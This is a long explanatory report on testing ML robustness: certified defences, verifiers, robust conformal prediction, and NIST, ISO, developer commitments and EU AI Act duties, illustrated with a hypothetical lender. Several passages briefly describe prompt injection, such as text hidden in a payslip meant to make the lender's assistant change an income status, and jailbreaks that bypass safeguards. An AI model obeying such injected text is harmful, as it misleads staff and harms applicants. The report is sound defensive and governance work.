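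The tester can only estimate *p*, so the certificate comes with a small chance of error. To be 99.9% sure that *p* is at least 0.95, the tester needs about 95,200 of 100,000 copies to get the same class. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* is only 0.933, so with σ at 0.5 the radius can't exceed 0.75. With 100,000 copies, it can reach 1.9.

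### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy left after an attack.

Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, with the best σ they found for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
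|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Later training methods have improved on these figures, but the trade-off between accuracy and radius remains, because more noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

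The radii are also smaller than they look. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each. But an ImageNet picture contains 150,528 numbers, and changing all of them by 4/255, the budget in the RobustBench ranking, requires a radius of about 6.1. If an attacker changes every number equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness step. These certificates therefore provide little evidence of robustness to the attacks that testers usually run on ImageNet.

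### Verifiers

Formal verification, the subject of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, analyses the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its answers. An exact verifier determines whether a harmful change exists within the budget. A bounding verifier calculates a range of possible values for each layer, and certifies the input if the ranges guarantee that the correct class scores highest. If the ranges are too wide, the result is inconclusive, even though the input may be safe. For example, if a network sends the same value between 0 and 1 along two paths and subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but simple ranges give anything from −1 to 1. The leading tools start with bounds like these, then split the problem into smaller regions until they have proved each one safe or found a counterexample.

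Whether a verification tool can prove a property depends on the type of network and the change allowed, as well as on the network's size. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters. It proved only 123 of 200 properties (61.5%) of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, even though each pixel could change by at most 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team designed this test and removed the easy cases, so that percentage understates how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images. Three tools settled all 186 questions about a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. The lender's model has 20 fields, of which an applicant can misstate five, so exact verification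 may well be practical if the model is a small neural network.

One benchmark uses image networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. Its developer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. These are four of the six networks:

| Images and budget per pixel | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
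| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, because the verifier ran out of time on many images. At 8/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% that the best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench keeps under attack. Anyone who insists on proof at 8/255 has to accept a much less accurate model.

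Verifiers also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties but made ten such errors on other benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed nearly all images with known attacks from the transformer test, so a false proof there would be hard to notice. A tester should run a second verifier where possible and attack some of the certified inputs. If an attack succeeds within the budget, the proof or the software is wrong. Rounding can also matter very close to a boundary, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round.

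### Certifying confidence

A certificate that an attack can't change the answer doesn't guarantee that the confidence will stay the same. Emde and colleagues, whose attacks on calibration appear above, also worked out how to limit the damage from such attacks. They start from a smoothed classifier with two certificates for each input. One guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, and the other gives the lowest and highest confidence the classifier can report there.

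The worst-case Brier score follows directly. An attacker does the most damage by pushing each right answer to its lowest possible confidence, $l_i$, and each wrong answer to its highest, $u_i$:

$$\text{worst-case Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\Big]$$

In a two-answer example, the model's confidence can range from 0.60 to 0.95 on the right answer and from 0.50 to 0.80 on the wrong one. The squared error is largest at 0.60 for the right answer, (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, and at 0.80 for the wrong one, 0.80² = 0.64, so the worst-case average is 0.40.

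The same ranges are useful to an operator with a confidence threshold. With the lender's 90% threshold, the wrong answer would always go to staff, because no attack within the radius can raise its confidence above 0.80. The right answer might or might not go to staff. The lender could count how many applications have a range entirely on one side of the threshold without using a calibration score.

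Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound than the Brier score because it compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, so the worst confidence for one answer depends on the others. Suppose both answers above fall in one wide bin, where accuracy is 50%. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has confidence 0.60 and the wrong one 0.80. These average 0.70, so the gap is 0.20. If the attacker instead raises the right answer's confidence to 0.95, the average is 0.875 and the gap grows to 0.375. This increase lowers the right answer's Brier penalty but makes the ECE worse.

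With narrower bins, the attacker can also choose which bin each answer falls in. Ten bins and 2,000 answers allow up to 10²⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, too many to check, so Emde and colleagues use a numerical search that finds bad arrangements but does not prove that no worse one exists. Their estimate of worst-case ECE may therefore be too low, which is the more serious error for a guarantee. It could also be too high, if the certified ranges include confidences that no real attack can produce. The search found larger calibration errors than two simpler methods did, by up to about 0.2 in one comparison.

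The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for models whose certified accuracy is close to the highest at each radius. "Calibration training" means further training on images altered to make calibration worse, and the figures are for the better of two versions.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case Brier: adversarial training | Worst-case Brier: calibration training | Approximate worst-case ECE: adversarial training | Approximate worst-case ECE: calibration training |
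|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 | 0.194 | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 | 0.249 | 0.564 | 0.471 |

At a radius of 0.05, the guarantee is useful. At 1.00, it offers very little, because even the better model could have an ECE of 0.47. The calibration figures also cover only inputs whose answers are certified at the given radius, which excludes many images at the larger radii. Calibration training helped most at those radii, but on ImageNet the difference was only one or two points.

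Certification also takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and they used only 500 ImageNet images. At that rate, certifying the lender's 10,000 past loans would take a billion runs, which is manageable for a small model but very demanding for a large one.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method needs labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each one, the tester calculates a score, for instance one minus the probability the model gave the correct class. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

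If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For a classifier that gives three classes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two. A large set is a sign of uncertainty. The lender could grant a loan automatically when the set contains only "will repay" and send the application to staff when it contains both answers.

The guarantee holds for any model, even a poor one, but only on average over inputs, and only if new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples. An attacker breaks the last condition. If the second class is correct and the attacker lowers its probability from 0.24 to 0.12, that class drops out of the set.

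*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) restores the guarantee by combining conformal prediction with randomised smoothing. It averages each score over noisy copies of the input and converts the average with $\Phi^{-1}$. An attacker who moves the input by at most δ can then raise the converted score by at most δ/σ, so adding δ/σ to the threshold offsets the attack. The paper sets σ to twice δ, which adds 0.5 to the threshold. If the probabilities in the example are averages over noisy copies, the converted threshold rises from 1.04 to 1.54. The set now includes every class with a probability above about 0.06, so it grows from two classes to all three.

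Gendler and colleagues tested this with a target of 90%. The table gives the share of attacked images whose set contained the right class.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack budget (straight-line distance) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary method | 27.3% | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Averaged scores, ordinary threshold | 86.8% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Averaged scores, raised threshold | Just above 90% | Just above 90% | Just above 90% |

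Averaging the scores accounts for most of the recovery, though part of it comes from using networks trained on noisy images. The raised threshold adds only the last few points and makes the sets larger.

Gendler and colleagues' experiment worked better than their proof, which left out the error from estimating each average with 64 or 256 noisy copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later researchers found the guarantee invalid and corrected it, but that the corrected version often produces trivial sets, which are useless for making decisions. The paper's own method takes its bounds from a neural network verifier instead of from noise.

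Later work has mostly tried to keep the guarantee while shrinking the sets or reducing computation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs a single noisy copy per input and reports smaller sets on average than methods that use about 100. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also handles yes-or-no data by flipping entries at random, which suits parts of a loan form better than adding Gaussian noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Besides building robust sets, it can leave the ordinary sets unchanged and calculate how far their coverage could fall for every attack budget at once, so an operator who can't accept larger sets can still measure the risk.

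*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold on examples that the tester has attacked. It gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance, depending on how the tester's attack compares with the real one. It also finds that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller.

Coverage means little without set size, because a set that lists every class always contains the right one. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), sets for unattacked CIFAR-100 images contained the right class about 90% of the time under several training methods, but their average size ranged from about 8 to 74 of the 100 classes. With two classes, as in lending, a set can only grow by including both answers, so a robust version would protect the lender by sending more applications to staff.

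### Text and language models

Certificates need a distance measure that separates harmless changes from harmful ones, and nobody has a good one for the meaning of text. A limit on the number of changed words would allow an attacker to add "not" to "income verified", but would exclude an honest description of the same job in different words. A prompt injection doesn't fit such a limit, because the attacker can add whole paragraphs.

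The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition avoids the problem by working with sentences after a language model converts them to lists of numbers. Its developers took requests for medical advice and questions such as whether a chatbot is human. They altered characters and words in each sentence, had a language model paraphrase it, and converted every version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

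Ladner and colleagues report that two tools settled all 1,080 cases, with a limit of 20 seconds each. The tools proved 418 and found a misclassified point in the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample doesn't prove that an attack exists. A proof can also miss attacks, because a paraphrase that the developers didn't generate may fall outside the box. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers it classifies. The developers suggest using such classifiers to screen inputs for a larger system, but that system would still have no certificate.

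A restriction outside the model can limit what the lender's assistant does without any measure of distance. If the assistant has no permission to change an income's status, no text in a payslip can make it do so, although the text could still mislead the employee who reads the assistant's summary.

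## What voluntary frameworks ask for

The invented lender chose its own attackers, measures and pass marks. Several organisations publish voluntary guidance for this work. Most of it covers what testers should examine and record, but whoever runs the system sets the numbers.

### NIST's risk management framework

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The outcomes below are for three subcategories of Measure. The suggested tests come from *Measure*, part of the Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework.

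| Subcategory | Outcome | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5: validity and reliability | Demonstrate both, and document how far the results hold outside the conditions of development | Define the operating conditions, report the variance of results, and try scenarios that differ from normal operation |
| 2.6: safety | Show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely | Stress the system with drifting data, high load and conditions beyond its known limits, and recreate past incidents |
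| 2.7: security and resilience | Evaluate and document both | Have a red team attack the system, compare claimed with actual performance, and track measures such as time to bypass |

NIST discusses robustness under validity, as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including unexpected ones. It lists adversarial examples under security, so a team that looked only under "robustness" might never attack its model. In the lender's test matrix, missing fields and economic shift therefore belong to 2.5 and 2.6, and the two attack rows belong to 2.7.

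Subcategory 2.7 calls for evaluation and documentation, so a lender whose attackers succeeded on 60% of goals could meet it by documenting that result. Subcategory 2.6 is stricter because the remaining risk must not exceed a tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so one lender could accept a 5% attack success rate and another 20%, and both could say they follow the framework.

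Under other parts of Measure, assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Organisations should also document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and check whether their metrics work. Time to bypass is similar to expert hours per successful attack, a figure missing from developers' reports on language models.

None of the three subcategories covers agreement between confidence and accuracy. The framework mentions calibration only as one of the tasks in building a model. Its closest requirement is that a system fail safely beyond its knowledge limits, and the Playbook adds that operators should warn users when outputs may be unreliable. Both depend on well-calibrated confidence, so it would make sense to report the error rate above the threshold under 2.6.

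### The generative AI profile and the attack taxonomy

NIST's generative AI profile (2024) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, and is more specific about attacks. One action is red-teaming against prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning and other attacks. Others are regular adversarial testing and checks that fine-tuning has not weakened a model's safeguards.

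Several actions concern test quality. The people running a red-teaming exercise should not be directly involved in developing the model, and the organisation should keep a record of the instructions it gave them. It should also avoid drawing conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments, and estimate the errors in its own metrics. For the lender's assistant, estimating those errors would include measuring how often an automated judge scores a failed attack as a success.

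But the action on red-teaming doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker should get, or whether the attacker should know the defence. A developer could run a fixed list of old injections once and report that it had tested for prompt injection. The twelve defences that Nasr's team broke show how misleading such a test can be.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides a vocabulary but no testing procedure. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and gives each type an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Citing these identifiers makes it easier to see whether two reports cover the same kind of attack, but a report still needs to state the perturbation budget or number of attempts.

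The taxonomy does not cover failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Its index has no separate entry for attacks on calibration. A tester could classify such an attack as evasion, but should then state that it changed the model's confidence but not its answer.

**Revisions in 2026.** NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will then update the Playbook, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, as NIST notes in the framework's online edition. None of those topics directly concerns robustness testing, but a revision could also change the Measure subcategories. A report or contract that cites the framework should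 therefore name the version.

NIST is also adding documents to accompany the framework. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Its draft cybersecurity profile for AI was open for comment until 30 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity framework profile for Artificial Intelligence*. An initiative on standards for AI agents began in February, but Schlenoff noted in a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. The lender therefore has no agreed standard for testing its assistant.

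### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation that adopts it sets a policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls. Under the one on verification and validation, the organisation defines and documents how it will test its systems and by what criteria. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. An outside body can audit and certify the organisation, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for such bodies.

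This kind of certificate covers a process. It is not a test result for any model, and it is unrelated to the mathematical guarantees that are also called certificates. An auditor could confirm that the lender has a test plan, runs it after every retraining and has a manager review the failures, even if attackers succeed on 40% of goals and the manager has accepted that figure. The auditor doesn't normally attack the model. Tekeste and colleagues similarly describe robustness as a property of a model and governance as a property of an organisation, and they say governance offers no direct technical assurance.

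The certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a supplier with working procedures is more likely to repeat its tests after an update and keep records of the results. The buyer should ask which products and departments the certificate covers, and ask for the latest test report on the model it will use.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals directly with robustness testing, but only for neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and describes a process that starts with stating the robustness goal and planning the test. Part 2 (2023) covers formal verification and has the tester define the region of inputs and the property to prove.

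Neither part sets a minimum level of robustness, so a network could fail on most of its inputs in a test that followed the standard. If the lender's model is made of decision trees, the series doesn't apply to it directly, although similar methods exist for trees.

### What AI developers promise

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail. The first commitment was internal and external red-teaming for risks including weapons, cyber capabilities and harm to society. Another was public reporting, including on the adversarial tests used to decide whether a model was fit for release. The commitments did not define how much testing was enough, and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

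Leading developers have also written their own safety frameworks, which mainly concern severe misuse and loss of control. The developer tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of a capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and promises stronger safeguards if it has. Robustness to attack matters because a safeguard that a jailbreak can bypass gives little protection. Blurred images, missing fields and calibration are not main concerns.

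The developer writes the thresholds, usually runs the tests and can change the framework. Anthropic, for example, comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it drops the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

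The reasoning is that if a developer without a lead stops alone, a rival may soon build an equally dangerous model, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the pause will have achieved little. That is a serious argument, but it makes the promise depend on what other companies do and on Anthropic's own judgment of how large its lead is. Outsiders also can't treat a developer's framework as a fixed standard, because anyone who relied on the earlier pledge had no way to hold the company to it.

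Outside checking may increase. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable.

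Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord at least provides for an auditor. How much that helps will depend on what the auditor examines. An audit of internal controls, like an ISO audit, can confirm that a company followed its procedure without measuring how often attacks succeed.

### The texts compared

| Text | Degraded inputs | Adversarial inputs | Calibration | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
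| NIST AI RMF 1.0 and Playbook | Yes, as drift, stress and unexpected conditions | Yes | Not as a measure of confidence | The organisation sets it |
| NIST generative AI profile | In general terms, through tests in real-world scenarios | Yes, with named attacks | No test | The organisation sets it |
| NIST attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | Out of scope | Yes, its whole subject | No entry in its index | None |
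| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific test | No specific test | No specific test | The organisation sets its criteria |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Yes | Yes | Not its subject | The tester sets the goal |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Yes, through red-teaming | No | None |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Not a main subject | Yes, mainly for safeguards against misuse | Not a main subject | The developer sets thresholds |
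| White House accord, 2026 | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | None reported |

Calibration is the clearest gap. An organisation could follow any of these texts and never measure it, with or without an attacker.

The lack of pass marks is easier to defend, because a 5% attack success rate might be tolerable for a film recommender and disastrous for a system that opens bank accounts. But if the operator sets the pass mark, readers need to know whether it was set before the operator saw the results.

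### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

One argument for voluntary frameworks is speed. NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and it can add a profile for a new field without waiting for a legislature. Organisations can fit the tests to their own systems, and a shared vocabulary helps buyers and suppliers in different countries understand each other. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

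Companies can choose only the easy parts of a voluntary framework. NIST tells users of the Playbook that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. A company that skips the attack tests faces no penalty, and it may still gain a reputation for responsibility by signing up. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed.

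Their study is the best measurement so far of how well companies followed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for all the risks named in the commitments. Companies averaged 34.4% on the commitment to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, for instance by paying bounties, and eight scored zero.

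Scores for protecting model weights were even lower. This matters for robustness because an attacker who steals the weights can run white-box attacks. The paper reports the average as 17% in its summary but 22.9% in its results. The individual scores support 17%, since eleven companies scored zero, three scored 66.7%, and the other two must each have scored 33.3%.

The scores measure published evidence, not the share of promises kept. A company may have tested thoroughly without publishing the results, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some scores are also too generous, because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling such content. The study doesn't show what the commitments changed, since the companies might have done the same work without them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged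 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten, possibly because companies already investing in safety had more to report.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment, for example six months after signing. They also note there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better.

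### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A contract can make a framework's suggestions binding. If the lender buys its assistant from a supplier, it can make payment depend on passing a prompt-injection test. The clause should specify the attacker, the number of attempts, the measure and the required value, and give the lender the right to repeat the test after each update. A clause that only requires the supplier to "align with the NIST framework" would achieve little, since the supplier could choose which suggestions to follow.

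Public procurement can have the same effect on a larger scale. NIST is preparing AI additions, called overlays, to Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards* reports that the overlays are meant to help federal agencies manage threats specific to AI. Agencies already have to apply controls from this catalogue to their systems, so companies selling them AI may have to meet the new ones too.

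Some US states have passed laws that give companies a legal defence if they follow NIST guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence and also recognised ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators later postponed the act. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not itself create a legal requirement or defence, so either would have to come from a law or a contract.

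A defence of this kind gives a company a reason to keep good test records, even if no regulator asks for them. It may also encourage the company to do only the minimum that a court would call substantial compliance. Because the NIST texts set no pass mark, a court would have to decide whether a weak attack test was enough.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them, with fines for violations. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

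## What binding rules require, and how the two approaches compare

Unlike voluntary frameworks, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes testing a legal duty for some systems and backs it with fines. Its detailed requirements cover high-risk systems, which are either safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The hypothetical lender's scoring model is therefore high-risk. Because the lender both developed and uses the model, it has the duties of a "provider" and a "deployer".

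### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. It then adds more specific duties:

| Duty | Where it applies to the lender |
|---|---|
| Declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics, in the instructions for use | Results on ordinary applications |
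| Be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Missing fields, economic shift |
| Be resilient to outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | The two attack rows of the test matrix |
| Take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data or models, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | Attack tests, query limits, protection of the model's weights |
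| Limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release | Retraining every three months |

The Act uses "robustness" only for unintended disturbances and puts attacks under "cybersecurity", so a tester has to match their own terms to the Act's. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act never defines robustness. They read "as resilient as possible", the wording for unintended disturbances, as stricter than the plain "resilient" that applies to attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. Even under the stricter wording, the Act takes into account the system's purpose and the state of the art, and accepts some remaining risk.

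Article 15 contains no pass mark. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The lender therefore still proposes its own pass marks, but it must fix them before it tests, which was only good practice under the voluntary frameworks.

The provider also chooses the accuracy metric, and this choice can hide a loss of robustness. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 applicants repay and 1,000 default. On clean data, a model correctly identifies 8,800 of those who repay and 600 of those who default. When fields are missing, it identifies 8,900 and 300. Overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 92%, but the share of defaulters the model catches falls from 60% to 30%. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some metrics than others, and they want standards to include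 guidance for providers on choosing a metric.

The duty to perform "consistently" is just as vague. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric varies over time, but nobody has set a limit on that variation. The lender needs to at least repeat the tests after each retraining.

Retraining also risks creating feedback loops, because each new version trains only on applicants whom an earlier version or the staff approved. Nolte and colleagues read the specific duty on feedback loops as covering models that learn continuously, but argue that loops in other models may still need to be addressed to keep those models accurate.

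**When an applicant is the attacker.** Article 15 protects against "unauthorised third parties". A loan applicant may fill in the form but may not lie on it, so it isn't obvious whether someone who overstates their income counts as unauthorised. Under a test proposed by Nolte and colleagues, a weakness is specific to AI if replacing the model with fixed rules written by people would remove it. A false income could fool fixed rules too, so by this test it is an ordinary fraud problem. If the applicant gets a loan by changing its stated purpose to exploit an odd pattern in the trained model, the weakness is specific to AI. A cautious lender would test for both, because the loss is the same.

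### Calibration is missing here too

Article 15 doesn't mention calibration, and neither does the testing duty for general-purpose models in Article 55. But calibration could still matter legally in two ways.

The first is the meaning of accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests the technical standards for the Act, defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, only one possible metric. The lender's system is designed to decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones, so the lender could reasonably declare the error rate on cases above its 90% threshold as an accuracy metric.

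The second is the protection of "outputs or performance" against attack. A calibration attack that keeps a doubtful case from going to staff changes what the system does. It is less clearly an adversarial example, which the Act describes as an input designed to cause the model to "make a mistake", because the model's answer stays the same. A regulator might accept these arguments, but a lender that never measured calibration could still claim to have covered every item on Article 15's list.

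### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm people on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it alongside duties to notify the Commission and report incidents.

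This doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the lender's assistant. A supplier can test whether its model helps people build weapons without testing whether text hidden in a payslip can change an applicant's income status. The lender has to run that test itself, on the assistant with its own tools and permissions.

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories commit to writing a safety framework and deciding in advance which levels of risk are acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust to pressure such as jailbreaks, and they must bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The chapter covers much of what developers had already promised in their own frameworks.

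Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined. Providers that don't sign still have the legal duty. Under Article 55(2), they have to show another adequate way of complying, which the Commission then assesses. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either, because codes of practice carry no presumption of conformity.

**Fines.** A provider of a high-risk system that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A lender with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or up to €3 million if it counted as a small or medium-sized company. The 2026 amendment extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. Providers of general-purpose models face the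 same limits of €15 million or 3%, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

### How a standard turns "appropriate" into a test

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which come about in several steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee drafts a standard and sends it to national standards bodies for comment.
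3. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, authorities presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system does not comply. A provider can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but the lender would then have to persuade its supervisor, without the presumption, that a 5% attack success rate is "appropriate". Most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

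Under the 2025 request, CEN and CENELEC are to include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and to define accuracy levels and metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. If they do this for credit scoring, the lender might get the externally set pass mark it now lacks.

None of the standards with tests for Article 15 was ready when the first standard for the Act appeared in July 2026:

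| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026 and reported as cited in the Official Journal |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent out for comment on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229 series | Still unpublished when EN 18286 appeared |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls EN 18286 the first standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it applies from 14 October 2026, following Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a model is robust. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace EN 18286, because the Commission considers the ISO/IEC standard's goals and definitions different from the Act's.

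The accuracy and robustness standard matters most for the lender's missing-fields and economic tests. The parts of prEN 18229 seem to have been renumbered during drafting, so a contract or test report should give the draft's full title and date as well as its number.

The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is the most informative for testers. It has sections on most parts of a threat model and a test plan: choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing the tests, stating what the attacker knows, red-teaming, acceptance criteria, and the events in a system's life that trigger new tests.

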